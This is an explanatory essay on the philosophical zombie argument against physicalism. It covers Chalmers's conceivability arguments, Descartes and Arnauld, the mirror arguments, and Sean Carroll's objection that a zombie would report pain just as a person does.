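# Can you know you are not a philosophical zombie? The zombie argument, Descartes's cogito and Sean Carroll's objection

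## What a philosophical zombie is

A philosophical zombie is a being that is physically identical to a conscious person, down to the last particle, but has no experience. Few philosophers, if any, think such beings exist. Philosophers use the thought experiment mainly to ask whether a complete physical description of a person would leave out their consciousness, and also to ask how people know they are conscious.

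Suppose Anna stubs her toe on a door frame, and her zombie twin does the same in an identical house. In both of them, receptors in the toe fire, a signal runs up the spinal cord, the same neurons respond in the same order, and the same muscles pull the foot back. Both say "it hurts", limp to a chair, and walk round the door frame more carefully the next day. If a doctor asks how much it hurts, they give the same answer in the same tone of voice, and no scan could tell them apart. But Anna feels something unpleasant, while her twin feels nothing.

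### The basic terms

Anna has *phenomenal consciousness*, or experience for short, and her twin lacks it. A state is phenomenally conscious when there is something it is like to be in it. Anna's pain is such a state, unlike the work of her liver. The notion is hard to define further without using a synonym, and David Chalmers treats it as more or less primitive in *The Conscious Mind* (1996).

Ordinary mental words can have more than this one sense. "Pain" can mean the unpleasant feeling, but it can also mean the state that damage to the body tends to produce and that makes a creature pull away and complain, whatever that state feels like. Chalmers thinks that both belong to the everyday concept. People say, for instance, that a pain lasted all day even though there were times when they did not feel it. A mental word has a *functional* sense (Chalmers's own term is "psychological") when it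 names what a state does. In that sense, Anna's twin is in pain, and she also sees the door frame, remembers it and learns to avoid it. Chalmers's rough test for any such word is whether something could be a case of it without any particular feeling, which is possible for learning but not for sensation in its usual meaning.

*Physicalism* is the view that the physical facts fix every other fact, including the facts about experience. If it is true, putting every particle of Anna and her surroundings in place would be enough to make her toe hurt. Physicalists hold that consciousness is physical. Keith Frankish (2022) warns against the common misreading that they think the brain causes consciousness, or that consciousness accompanies what the brain does. Chalmers, who rejects physicalism, makes a similar observation. Many people who call themselves materialists (an older word for physicalists)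 say that the mind "arises from" the brain, yet nobody says that learning arises from the brain, because learning is simply a process in it. He suspects that people who talk of arising already believe in something beyond the physical.

A property dualist believes in that further thing. *Property dualism* is the view that physical things also have mental properties which the physical facts do not fix. On this view, Anna's brain has mass and electrical activity, and it also has the hurting as an extra property. Descartes believed in a soul, a separate mental substance that acts on the body. Chalmers, who defends property dualism, instead believes in one world with two kinds of properties and laws of nature that connect them. He thinks that, given those laws, any actual replica of Anna would hurt as she does.

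*Causal closure* is the principle that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. When Anna says "it hurts", movements in her throat cause the sound, nerve signals cause the movements, and earlier activity in her brain causes the signals, so every cause in the chain is physical. Chalmers accepts the principle on the grounds that the best current science supports it. He allows for a small loophole in quantum indeterminacy, but doubts that a non-physical mind could use it.

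*Epiphenomenalism* is the view that experiences have physical causes but no physical effects. On this view, the blow to the toe causes both the hurting and the cry, but the hurting does not help cause the cry. Anyone who accepts causal closure and thinks that experience is non-physical has reason to accept epiphenomenalism, since the cry already has a sufficient physical cause. Chalmers leaves open whether experience has effects, but he concedes that a full explanation of what people say about consciousness need never mention consciousness. He spends most of a chapter on the discomfort this causes him.

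### Physical, functional and behavioural duplicates

A behavioural duplicate of Anna acts exactly as she does, but its insides can be anything, so it can be much less like her than her twin is. An example is a puppet that a hidden operator controls by radio, so skilfully that when it stubs its toe it shouts, hops and complains just as Anna would. If the puppet has no experience, that is a problem for behaviourism, the view that having a mind is only a matter of being disposed to behave in certain ways, but for few other views of the mind.

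A functional duplicate matches Anna on the inside too, but only in its organisation. If each of her neurons were replaced with a silicon chip that responded to the same signals in the same way, the result would have the same pattern of causes and effects in a different material. Ned Block proposed a stranger version in 1978, in which each person in China does the work of one neuron, radio links serve as synapses, and together the people control a robot body with no brain. Many people doubt that such a system would feel anything. Chalmers expects that it would, and claims only that we can suppose otherwise without contradiction. If such a system felt nothing, that would count against functionalism, which holds that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role.

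Physicalism could still be true in that case. Robert Kirk points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* that many physicalists accept that a merely functional duplicate might lack experience. They can say that feeling depends on what a brain is made of, and that silicon is the wrong material. They can't say this about Anna's twin, who is made of the same material in the same arrangement. Kirk adds that the twin's behaviour must also have ordinary physical causes. If a spirit had to move her limbs, her lack of experience would show nothing about physics.

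### What a zombie is like to meet

The word "zombie" is an unfortunate choice because it makes people think of films. Chalmers distinguishes three kinds of zombie on his web page *Zombies on the web*. Hollywood zombies are reanimated corpses that eat human flesh, and there may well be something it is like for them to eat it. The zombies of Haitian tradition are people whom a sorcerer has robbed of their free will and perhaps their souls. Both kinds usually behave oddly, but a philosophical zombie behaves no more oddly than the person it duplicates.

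If Anna is cheerful, her zombie twin behaves cheerfully too. The twin laughs at the same jokes, cries at the same funerals and lies awake over the same worries, in the functional sense of "worry". She isn't acting, because an actor who fakes a sore toe has a different brain state from someone whose toe is sore, and the twin's brain state is exactly the same as Anna's. Chalmers describes his own zombie twin as a man obsessed with consciousness, who says he loves deep greens and purples and who argues with zombie materialists.

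Experimental evidence suggests that people find it hard to keep this picture in mind. In *Zombie Intuitions*, Fischer and Sytsma asked people with little or no training in philosophy to imagine that scientists copy a person molecule by molecule. The copy has the same body and brain and behaves just like the original, but "all is dark inside". One group read about a "zombie" and the other about a "duplicate", in otherwise identical stories. The researchers excluded everyone who failed checks on attention or comprehension, which left 247 answers. The zombie group was more willing to accept that the being would move slowly, have a lifeless face and feel no joy, although the story said that it behaved like an ordinary person. The duplicate group tended to agree that the being would have conscious experiences and an inner life, while the zombie group's average answer was close to neutral.

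Fischer and Sytsma take this as a reason to distrust the intuition that zombies are conceivable. That conclusion may be too hasty because, as Frankish objects, the word "duplicate" could mislead in the other direction, by suggesting a copy of everything that normally goes with a human body, including feelings. The evidence does establish the weaker claim that readers picture the lifeless face and joyless manner of film zombies even when the description rules out the lifeless face and fits poorly with the joyless manner.

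### Whether a zombie has beliefs

It is less clear what to say about the twin's thoughts. When she says "it hurts", does she believe it?

On the functional answer, she does. To believe that it is raining is, very roughly, to be in a state that rain tends to cause and that, together with one's other beliefs and desires, leads to behaviour that makes sense if it is raining. Anna's twin is in that state whenever Anna is. Chalmers finds this plausible for many beliefs. He believes that Don Bradman was the greatest cricketer of all time, and it seems to him that he could have held the same belief with quite different accompanying experiences, or only faint ones. It is a belief about Bradman because of its connection with Bradman and its role in Chalmers's thinking.

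Others answer that real thought needs experience. John Searle has argued that a belief is about something only because of a conscious state that accompanies it or that it can bring about. On his view, a being without consciousness has only "as-if" thought, so the twin no more thinks than a thermostat does. On a milder view, no particular belief needs any particular feeling, but a creature that never feels anything cannot have beliefs at all. Chalmers sees some appeal in this milder view, but replies that one could then speak of "pseudobelief", which would be like belief in most respects and would explain nearly as much of what people do.

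Beliefs about experience are the hardest case, because zombies have no experiences. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kirk describes someone who smells roasting coffee and says how much they love the smell. Their zombie twin makes the same remark. The twin's remark might be false, true in some weak sense, or neither, but it hardly seems to be a lie. Nigel Thomas argued in 1996 that each of these options leads to serious difficulties for defenders of the zombie idea.

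For most purposes, Chalmers avoids the dispute without resolving it. He uses "judgement" to mean what he and his zombie twin have in common, which is the disposition to say yes when asked and to act accordingly. A *phenomenal judgement* is a judgement, in this sense, about one's own experience, such as "I am in pain". A zombie could therefore share it.

Whether Descartes has any reply to the physicist Sean Carroll depends a good deal on which of the two answers one accepts. If the functional answer is right, Anna's twin wrongly believes that she is conscious, and she came to believe it by the same physical process that led Anna to say the same. Carroll asks how far Anna's own insistence can then count as evidence that she is conscious. If thought needs experience, the twin has no belief to be wrong about, and she can say Descartes's "I think" but cannot mean anything by it.

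### Where the idea came from

Descartes came close to the idea of a zombie when he took animals to be automata. But he thought that no machine could use language creatively or act sensibly in every kind of situation, so the behaviour of a human body without a mind would soon have shown that the mind was missing. Zombies became easier to imagine in the nineteenth century, when scientists began to expect physical explanations of human behaviour as well. T. H. Huxley concluded that people are "conscious automata" whose experiences have no effect on what they do. In 1931 G. F. Stout objected that, if Huxley were right, human bodies could have built the same bridges, spoken in Parliament and argued about materialism without anyone ever having experienced anything, which Stout found incredible.

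Keith Campbell gave the idea its modern form in 1970 with an "imitation man", whose brain states match ours in all their physical and chemical properties but who feels no pain and sees no colours. Kirk introduced the term "zombie" in two papers of 1974, and argued that if zombies are possible then physicalism is false. By 1979 he had become a physicalist, and he has since written several books and articles arguing that zombies are not even conceivable. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he judges that the early arguments, including his own, relied on much the same intuitions that they were supposed to support. Philosophers wrote little about zombies under that name for two decades after Kirk's 1974 papers. In 1996 Chalmers built the idea into a systematic case against physicalism, and it has been a standard topic since.

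### Two separate questions

Most of that literature is about whether zombies are *metaphysically possible*, meaning that such beings could have existed, whatever the laws of nature happen to be. Chalmers agrees that the laws of nature probably rule zombies out, but their metaphysical possibility would still be a serious problem for physicalism.

Whether zombies are possible and how you know that you are not one are separate questions. If zombies are possible, it does not follow that you should doubt whether you are conscious, just as the fact that you could have been born in another town gives you no reason to doubt where you were born. If they are impossible, any physical duplicate of Anna must feel what she feels, but one can still ask how Anna knows that she feels anything. Physicalism, if true, would guarantee that a body like hers has experience, but she did not find out that her toe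 hurt by examining her neurons and reasoning from physicalism. In *How Do You Know You Are Not a Zombie?*, Fred Dretske takes it for granted that you do know and asks only how, which he can do without first deciding whether zombies are possible.

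## The argument from conceivable zombies against physicalism

The best-known argument that zombies are possible begins with the fact that people can describe them without obvious contradiction. It descends from Descartes's argument that his mind was distinct from his body because he could clearly conceive of each without the other. One of his first readers replied that a person can clearly conceive of something impossible, and much of the debate about zombies still concerns that reply.

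### Descartes and the right-angled triangle

In the *Sixth Meditation* (1641), Descartes starts from the principle that God can create anything exactly as Descartes clearly and distinctly understands it. If he can clearly and distinctly understand one thing apart from another, God could separate them, so they must be two things. Descartes has a clear and distinct idea of himself as a thing that thinks and takes up no space, and a distinct idea of body as a thing that takes up space and does not think. He concludes that he is distinct from his body and could exist without it. He adds that it doesn't matter what kind of power would be needed to separate them, so a modern reader can drop God from the argument and keep the principle that whatever one clearly understands to be separable could exist separately.

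Antoine Arnauld, a French theologian who read the work before publication, thought the whole difficulty lay in this step. In Descartes's *Objections III and IV, and Replies*, he objects that a clear understanding of a thing can leave out part of its nature. Someone can understand what a geometrical figure is without thinking of anything special to circles, yet circles are figures. Similarly, people who believe that minds are bodies do not believe that every body is a mind, so they can agree that the general idea of body leaves out thought.

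Arnauld's most famous example is a man who is certain that a triangle is right-angled but, not knowing Pythagoras's theorem, denies that the square on its longest side equals the sum of the squares on the other two. The man clearly understands the triangle, so by Descartes's principle it could exist without that property, although every right-angled triangle has it. In the passage that Open Textbooks for Hong Kong reprints, Arnauld considers the reply that the man does not perceive clearly enough that the triangle is right-angled. He then asks why Descartes's perception of his own mind should be any clearer. Descartes may have failed to notice that taking up space belongs to his nature too.

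*Conceivability, possibility and essence* (2025) presents the exchange as a disagreement about how much one has to know. Arnauld demanded adequate knowledge of mind and body, while Descartes thought it enough to understand each as a complete thing. Descartes also answered that the triangle example is one-sided, because nobody can clearly understand a triangle as having Pythagoras's property without seeing that it is right-angled. He could, however, understand mind without body and body without mind. Defenders of zombies cannot use this answer as easily, because they rely only on conceiving of the physical facts without the experience.

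### The simple argument

Chalmers, in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, writes P for the conjunction of all the truths of microphysics, which specify the basic features of every fundamental physical thing in the universe. He writes Q for some truth about experience, such as the truth that someone is conscious. The argument then runs:

1. "P and not Q" is conceivable.
2. If "P and not Q" is conceivable, it is metaphysically possible.
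3. If "P and not Q" is metaphysically possible, physicalism is false.
4. So physicalism is false.

If Q is the truth that someone is conscious, "P and not Q" describes a world with all our physics and no experience anywhere. If Q is the truth that Anna's toe hurts, "P and not Q" requires only that Anna lack that pain. Chalmers's argument would work with an even smaller difference, such as a physical duplicate who for one moment sees a slightly different shade in the background.

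The least disputed premise is that the possibility of zombies would refute physicalism. Saul Kripke, whose work on necessity in the early 1970s shaped this debate, explained it with an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats. Suppose God creates the whole physical universe. Physicalists must hold that this is enough to create pains and smells too. If a zombie world is possible, God would have to do something more to add them. Philosophy Now's *The Zombie Threat to a Science of Mind* uses the example of Elton John and Reg Dwight. They are the same person, so not even God could separate them. Likewise, if pain were the firing of certain nerve fibres, nobody could have the firing without the pain, but Anna's zombie twin would.

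A few philosophers think physicalism could be true even if zombies are possible. Stephan Leuenberger has suggested that a physicalist could accept the possibility of a zombie world in which something non-physical stops the brain from producing experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this is hard to combine with the view that a pain is identical to a brain state, because then the brain state could not occur without the pain.

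### Ideal conceivability, and water that is not H2O

Zombies are easy to conceive of in a loose sense, but so are many impossible things, which makes it hard to infer anything from their conceivability. Christopher Hill, a physicalist, grants that zombies are conceivable because someone could fully master the concept of pain without having the concept of the matching brain state, or the other way round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that by this standard it is also conceivable that pi is a ratio of two whole numbers, which it is not.

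Chalmers therefore sets a high standard, which he calls ideal conceivability. A statement is ideally conceivable if even unlimited reflection, without observation, would not rule it out. "There is a flying pig" is ideally conceivable, but "2 + 2 = 5" is not. The negation of a difficult theorem may seem conceivable to nearly everyone, but it is not ideally conceivable, because an ideal reasoner would find the proof. Chalmers also distinguishes *negative* conceivability, where reflection finds no contradiction in a statement, from *positive* conceivability, where one can coherently imagine a situation in which the statement is true. He thinks zombies are conceivable in both ways.

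A different problem is that "water is not H2O" seems to be both ideally conceivable and impossible. Water is H2O, and Kripke argued that it could not have been anything else. A liquid with another composition would not be water, even if it looked and tasted the same. Yet no amount of reflection alone would reveal what water is made of.

Chalmers answers that there are two ways to evaluate a statement at a possible world. One example is the statement "water is not H2O", evaluated at a world where the clear, drinkable liquid in the rivers and seas is another chemical, XYZ. If this world turns out to be the one we live in, chemists have tested the sea and found XYZ, and we should conclude that water is not H2O. The statement is therefore true of the XYZ world *considered as actual*. But if chemists found H2O, as they really did, the XYZ world is only a way things might have been. The word "water"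 already refers to the stuff in our own rivers, so we should say that the XYZ world contains a liquid that resembles water but isn't water, which makes the statement false of that world *considered as counterfactual*.

A statement is *primarily possible* if it is true of some possible world considered as actual, and *secondarily possible* if it is true of some possible world considered as counterfactual. Secondary possibility is ordinary metaphysical possibility. "Water is not H2O" is primarily possible but not secondarily possible, so it is not a counterexample to the principle that whatever is ideally conceivable is primarily possible. There is a possible world that fits what we imagine, and our only mistake is to call the liquid in it "water".

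Physicalism is a claim about ordinary metaphysical possibility, so Chalmers still has to get from primary to secondary possibility. He can do so if the words in "P and not Q" pick out the same things on both ways of evaluating them. Words for experience seem to do this. A liquid can look and taste like water without being water, but a state that feels exactly like pain is pain. Words such as "mass" may not pick out the same things both ways. Physicists identify mass by what it does, such as resisting acceleration. In another world a different property might have the same effects, and "mass" might name only the property that has them here.

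| Statement | Possible world | Considered as actual | Considered as counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Water is not H2O" | XYZ fills the seas | True | False |
| "Nobody is in pain" | Nothing feels painful | True | True |
| P, all the physical truths | Other properties do the jobs of mass and charge | True | False, if "mass" names only the property that does the job here |

The case of mass leaves a gap in the argument. The particles in the zombie world we conceive of might behave just as ours do, but different underlying properties might produce that behaviour. The zombies would then not be full physical duplicates of us, and our experience might depend on the properties they lack. *Russellian monism* is the view that it does. Bertrand Russell held that science reveals only how the basic physical properties relate to one another, not what they are in themselves. Russellian monists add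 that the hidden nature of these properties is either experience or some simpler ingredient from which pains and colours arise.

Chalmers accepts that nothing in the argument rules this out, so he builds it into the conclusion:

1. "P and not Q" is ideally conceivable.
2. If "P and not Q" is ideally conceivable, it is primarily possible.
3. If "P and not Q" is primarily possible, then either it is secondarily possible or Russellian monism is true.
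4. If "P and not Q" is secondarily possible, physicalism is false.
5. So either physicalism is false or Russellian monism is true.

Few physicalists will want to answer the zombie argument by adopting Russellian monism. If the hidden properties count as physical, the view is a form of physicalism, but Chalmers observes that it has much in common with property dualism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it also seems to leave it a brute fact that the hidden properties in our world provide for experience while others that would play the same physical role do not. Philip Goff has proposed ruling out this response entirely by arguing from ghosts instead of zombies. A ghost, in his sense, is a subject of experience with no physical nature at all.

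The argument also needs the premise that Q is true, which means that someone is conscious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The 2D Argument Against Materialism* lists this premise first. If nobody were conscious, the actual world would be a zombie world, and its physical truths would leave nothing out. Illusionists reject this premise because they think the brain misrepresents phenomenal consciousness as existing.

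### Whether zombies only seem conceivable

Philosophers who reject the argument disagree about where it fails. When David Bourget and Chalmers asked academic philosophers about zombies in the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, about 16% accepted or leaned towards the view that zombies are inconceivable, 37% that they are conceivable but not possible, and 24% that they are possible. The largest group therefore accepts the premise that zombies are conceivable but denies that this makes them possible.

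In 1996 Chalmers found it obvious that zombies are conceivable, but he also gave supporting arguments. One of these, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, begins with a system like Block's, in which people do the work of neurons. If one can suppose without contradiction that this system feels nothing, then replacing the people with neurons should not make the supposition contradictory. A physicalist may well believe that neurons produce feeling and a crowd of people does not, but that would be a discovery about neurons and would not show that supposing otherwise is contradictory.

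Sean Carroll thinks zombies only seem conceivable. In Nautilus' *Zombies Must Be Dualists* (2016), an extract from his book *The Big Picture*, he compares them with water that contains no oxygen. Joseph Priestley, who isolated oxygen in 1774, could presumably have imagined such water easily, because he didn't know what water consists of. Carroll says that because we do know, we can see that water without oxygen is not conceivable. In his view, saying that Anna is in pain describes, in the vocabulary we use for people, something a physicist could describe as the behaviour of particles. If talk of experience is only a way of describing what physical systems do, a being that does all the same things without experience makes no more sense than water without oxygen.

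Chalmers's two ways of evaluating a statement already account for what Priestley imagined. He was imagining a possible world with a different watery liquid in it, and Carroll agrees that there may be such a world. The same explanation does not work for pain, since nothing could feel like pain without being pain. Carroll also acknowledges how much his comparison assumes, writing that until people know what consciousness is, they cannot tell whether the idea of a humanlike being without it makes sense. That is a reason to suspend judgement about zombies, but not to call them inconceivable unless one already accepts Carroll's account of experience.

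His comparison with prime numbers is better. Mind Matters' *The Philosopher's Zombie Still Walks and Physics Can't Explain It* (2022) quotes it from an essay by the journalist Dan Falk. Carroll imagines explaining prime numbers to someone 10,000 years ago, who might well think that there could be a largest one. A short proof rules this out. If you multiply all the primes on any finite list together and add one, the result leaves a remainder of one when divided by any of them, so it must have a prime factor that is not on the list. No unfamiliar world fits what the person had in mind, because they were supposing something contradictory. Mind Matters replies that a largest prime is perfectly conceivable and merely doesn't exist. But if "conceivable" is that loose, zombies being conceivable is no evidence that they are possible.

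Chalmers agrees that contradictions can stay hidden, which is why he requires ideal conceivability. But he denies that there could be an equivalent of the proof about primes for experience. He argues that physical descriptions describe only structure and dynamics, meaning how things stand to one another and how they change. One can deduce only further truths about structure and dynamics from such a description, however long it is. Reflection could therefore reveal a contradiction in the idea of a zombie only if the concept of experience were the concept of something with a certain function. Chalmers denies that it is, so he expects the gap to remain after any amount of further reflection or discovery.

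Keith Frankish suspects that the gap is a product of ignorance. According to Mind Matters, he thinks a physical account would no longer seem to leave anything out if people could really follow the activity of all 80 billion neurons in a brain. Daniel Dennett similarly argued that people who claim to conceive of zombies underestimate the task and end up imagining something that violates their own definition. Daniel Stoljar thinks we probably do not yet know all the relevant kinds of physical fact, in which case nobody is in a position to conceive of a being that shares them all. Nobody can test these claims without the missing knowledge. Chalmers at least gives a reason for his prediction, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks "pain" means a state with a certain function.

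In Fischer and Sytsma's experiment, people credited a molecular copy with less of an inner life when the story called it a "zombie" than when it called it a "duplicate". This is a reason to distrust first reactions to the thought experiment. It weakens the argument from structure and dynamics much less, because that argument does not depend on how anyone pictures a zombie. Chalmers can also avoid the misleading picture of zombies from films by restating his case with the duplicate who briefly sees a slightly different shade.

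Since turning against the zombie idea, Kirk has tried to find a hidden contradiction in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his argument, if a zombie world is conceivable, making its inhabitants conscious would require adding something non-physical that has no effects, because everything they do already has a physical cause. But people attend to their experiences, compare them with one another and remember them years later, which Kirk calls being in *epistemic contact* with them. Attending, comparing and remembering are causal processes, so experiences without effects could take no part in them. The brain would have to carry out these processes alone. Its only connections with the experiences would be that it caused them and that their structure matched the structure of its activity, and Kirk argues that this would not put anyone in epistemic contact with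 them. Anyone who conceives of zombies must therefore think of experience both as something people are in contact with and as something they could not be in contact with.

Chalmers replies that people are *acquainted* with their experiences, a relation that he thinks is closer than any causal one and does not require the experiences to have effects. In response to a related argument by John Perry, he also denies that only people who already think experience has no effects can conceive of zombies. Many physicalists find zombies conceivable and believe that pain makes people cry out. Kirk, however, needs only a weaker claim than Perry's, that if zombies were conceivable, a world of experiences without effects would be conceivable too. He argues that such a world is not conceivable. Whether he has found a contradiction depends on whether someone could know about an experience that had no effect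 on them.

### The step from conceivable to possible

Physicalists who grant that zombies are conceivable usually say that conceivability concerns what we can know rather than how things could be, so it doesn't show that zombies are possible. Hill and Brian McLaughlin argue that sensations are identical with brain states, and that people can learn this only from experience, as they learned that water is H2O. If sensations are brain states, any physical duplicate of our world contains the same sensations, even if we can easily conceive of one that doesn't.

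Chalmers argues that the comparison with water fails once we separate the two ways of evaluating a statement. "Water is H2O" is false of the XYZ world considered as actual. Physicalists like Hill and McLaughlin need a truth that holds at every possible world on both ways of evaluating it, but that even ideal reflection could not establish. Chalmers calls this a *strong necessity*. He thinks that there are none, that any would be brute and inexplicable, and that the only motive for believing in one here is to save physicalism.

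Chalmers goes through more than a dozen alleged examples of strong necessities. If a god exists necessarily, but no reasoning could prove it, then "there is a god" is one. Chalmers replies that a world without a god is conceivable, so any god exists contingently at best. He finds mathematics harder to deal with, because some truths of advanced set theory, such as the continuum hypothesis or its negation, might be beyond the reach of even an ideal reasoner. He doubts that such statements are determinately true or false. He adds that nobody can positively imagine a situation in which a mathematical truth is false, so these cases threaten only the version of his argument that relies on negative conceivability.

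*The Inconceivability Argument* (Cutter 2023) discusses two examples from Jonathan Schaffer that are harder to dismiss. Philosophers who believe in sets mostly think that if Confucius exists, the set whose only member is Confucius must also exist. Yet one can coherently imagine that there are people and no sets. Similarly, most philosophers think that particles arranged like a chair must compose something. Yet one can coherently imagine the particles in that arrangement and no further object. None of these words works like "water", so there is no equivalent of XYZ to explain the mistake. Denying that there are any sets or chairs doesn't help, because people who deny it generally think that sets and chairs are impossible, and they can still conceive of them.

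On Schaffer's view, the principle that takes us from brains to experience is like those that take us from members to sets and from particles to chairs. All of these principles are necessary, but we can't establish any of them by reflection. This is the best case against the step from conceivable to possible, because it does not make a special exception for consciousness. A dualist can reply that whether the particles compose a further object is not a substantive question, and Chalmers himself has defended a view of roughly this kind. But as Cutter says, opponents of physicalism would do better not to rely on such a contentious claim.

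Polcyn, in *Does the Conceivability of Zombies Entail Their Possibility?*, also challenges the step from conceivability to possibility. A concept of experience and a concept of microphysics could be distinct and still refer to the same property in every possible world considered as actual. Zombies would then be conceivable without being even primarily possible. Polcyn sees no good reason to rule this out.

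The *phenomenal concept strategy* is an attempt to explain how zombies could be conceivable even if physicalism is true. Phenomenal concepts are the ones we use to think about what our experiences are like, such as "the way I see blue". Brian Loar argued that they are recognitional, like your concept of a kind of cactus that you can pick out on sight, whereas the concepts of physics are theoretical. Someone could have a concept of each kind and never discover by reflection that both referred to the same property. Hill and McLaughlin add that we use one mental faculty to imagine experiences and another to imagine physical processes. A pain and its brain state would therefore seem separable even if they were identical.

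Chalmers answers that a psychological explanation of why we can conceive of something does not show that it is impossible. For example, we use different processes to imagine colours and shapes, yet red squares are possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises a dilemma he also poses for everyone who follows this strategy. Let C be whatever feature of our minds is supposed to explain our special knowledge of experience. If we can conceive of all the physical truths holding without C, then C is as hard to explain physically as experience was. If we cannot, zombies would have C too, so C cannot explain how our knowledge differs from theirs.

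A physicalist could accept that zombies would have C, and say that C was meant to explain only why the gap looks so convincing, since it would look convincing to a zombie too. The point about red squares does show that the strategy can't prove zombies impossible. But Loar asked only why anyone should assume that two different concepts must stand for two different properties, which is a fair question to ask someone who offers a proof that physicalism is false.

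### The mirror argument

If conceivability is a guide to possibility, physicalists can use it as well. In 2007 Frankish did so with *anti-zombies*. An anti-zombie is a physical duplicate of one of us that is conscious purely because of the physical facts about it. The argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version comes to this:

1. Anti-zombies are conceivable.
2. Whatever is conceivable is possible.
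3. So anti-zombies are possible.
4. If anti-zombies are possible, zombies are impossible.
5. So zombies are impossible.

Zombies and anti-zombies cannot both be possible. Suppose that Anna could have an anti-zombie twin. The physical facts about this twin would be enough by themselves to make her toe hurt. Anna's zombie twin would share all those physical facts, so the zombie's toe would hurt too, and she would not be a zombie. Philosophers often put the point in terms of S5, the standard logic of metaphysical possibility, in which whatever is possibly necessary is necessary. So if it is possible that the physical facts necessitate experience, they do.

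Peter Marton and Scott Sturgeon had already published similar arguments. In 2010, Richard Brown argued that if anti-zombies are conceivable, zombies are not even conceivable. In 2017, Campbell, Copeland and Deng argued that every conceivability argument has a mirror argument, which one can reject only by undermining the original, and concluded that all such arguments are "logically bankrupt". In his 2021 paper *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics*, Carroll starts from the claim that "physicalist consciousness" is conceivable, meaning that one can conceive of a world containing only physical stuff, in which certain physical processes amount to someone's experiencing the redness of red. If that is conceivable, it is possible, and so zombies are impossible.

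In 1999 Katalin Balog proposed a different kind of mirror argument, in which zombie philosophers give the argument from conceivable zombies in the same words as ours. Its conclusion is false in their world, because physicalism is true there. Balog argues that if the argument were sound when we gave it, it would also be sound when they did, so it is not sound when we give it. Chalmers replies that the zombies' version depends on a false premise, that someone is conscious, since nobody in their world is. His reply works if we know that this premise is true of us, but Carroll's objection about introspection casts doubt on whether we do.

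Zombies and anti-zombies cannot both be possible. If both are conceivable, something conceivable is impossible, which contradicts the zombie argument's second premise, that whatever is conceivable is possible. If only one is conceivable, a dualist cannot show which one it is by reporting that zombies seem conceivable, because physicalists report the same about anti-zombies. This does not show that physicalism is true. Carroll claims only that people will judge zombies conceivable if and only if they judge physicalist consciousness inconceivable, and he expects neither argument to persuade anyone satisfied with the other side.

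Chalmers tries to break the tie by denying that anti-zombies are conceivable in the demanding sense. Conceiving of a zombie world requires conceiving only of what it contains, while conceiving of an anti-zombie requires conceiving that its physical features are enough to make it conscious, which is a claim about every possible world. That claim may be conceivable in the weak sense that nobody can see an immediate contradiction in it, but Chalmers doubts that it is conceivable in any stronger sense. One could therefore allow the step from conceivable to possible only for statements about what a world contains, which would block the mirror argument but not the zombie argument.

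Chalmers thinks the restriction is defensible, but he prefers a stronger answer. He holds that ideal reflection can establish the link between conceivability and possibility. If zombies are also conceivable, as he thinks, then ideal reflection can rule out physicalism, so physicalism is not ideally conceivable. This is unlikely to persuade physicalists, who can start from the conceivability of anti-zombies and reason in the same way to the inconceivability of zombies. The restriction is more promising, because describing a world differs from describing what all worlds must be like. But its supporters need a reason to adopt it other than that it rescues the zombie argument. Chalmers notes that many people find it very hard to imagine that consciousness is a physical process, but he concedes that this is not obvious enough to serve as a premise against physicalism.

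### Cutter's argument from inconceivability

Cutter does use it as a premise. He rejects physicalism, but he has never found the argument from zombies entirely convincing. He thinks that physicalism is implausible less because we can conceive of brains without experience than because we cannot conceive of brains being all there is to experience. His argument is:

1. It is inconceivable that Q holds wholly in virtue of any collection of physical truths.
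2. If it is inconceivable that Q holds wholly in virtue of some collection of physical truths, then Q does not hold wholly in virtue of them.
3. If Q does not hold wholly in virtue of any collection of physical truths, physicalism is false.
4. So physicalism is false.

"Wholly in virtue of" means that one fact constitutes another, which is different from causing it. If cars slow down after an accident, and the cars behind them slow down for miles, there is a traffic jam wholly in virtue of what the cars are doing. We can conceive of a bearded man causing a traffic jam by saying "abra kadabra", but not of there being a traffic jam wholly in virtue of his saying it. Nor can we conceive of a lump of matter being bright pink wholly in virtue of being spherical.

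Cutter finds it just as inconceivable that the lump should have a vivid experience of pink wholly in virtue of being spherical. He then adds to the physical facts in steps. He lets the lump be any arrangement of parts in space, then lets the arrangement change over time, then adds causal relations between earlier and later stages, and finally adds any mathematical structure. He finds it no easier at any step to conceive that these facts constitute an experience of pink. Since he takes physics to be entirely about structure and dynamics, he concludes that no physical facts would constitute one.

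Cutter's step from "inconceivable" to "false" relies on two principles that are narrower than the claim that every truth is conceivable. He allows that some fundamental properties may be beyond the grasp of any possible mind. One principle is that every physical truth is conceivable. The other is that if one fact holds wholly in virtue of others, and a mind could conceive of all these facts together, then it could also conceive of the first fact holding in virtue of the others. He knows of no plausible exception outside the debate about consciousness.

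Several objections to the original argument do not apply to this one. The examples of sets and chairs show at most that some conceivable things are impossible, whereas a counterexample to Cutter would have to be something inconceivable but true. The phenomenal concept strategy does not obviously help physicalists here either, because it is meant to explain why we can conceive of more than is possible. Cutter also blocks the mirror argument, because he denies that anyone can positively conceive of physicalist consciousness. Russellian monism survives this argument, as it survived the original. Cutter concludes that anyone who accepts the zombie argument should also accept his, but that one can reasonably accept only his.

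The argument then depends on whether it is inconceivable that physical facts should constitute an experience. Cutter concedes that his series of steps falls well short of proving this. The series begins with a sphere and ends with something as complicated as a brain, and a physicalist would expect the early steps to produce no experience. Carroll, unlike Cutter, believes he can conceive of physical facts constituting an experience. In his view, Anna is in pain in virtue of what her particles are doing, much as there is a traffic jam in virtue of what the cars are doing.

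## Sean Carroll's objection that a zombie would say the same

Carroll has another objection to the zombie argument, which does not depend on whether he can conceive of physical facts constituting an experience. He grants for the sake of argument that zombies are conceivable, but says that introspection cannot give someone who believes this any reason to be a dualist.

### The stubbed toe

In the extract from *The Big Picture* that Nautilus published in 2016, Carroll imagines a zombie that stubs its toe. It cries out, because a person would. If someone asks why, it says that it stubbed its toe and that it hurts. We presume that a person who says this is telling the truth. But the zombie feels no pain, so Carroll says it must be lying, and asks why zombies lie all the time.

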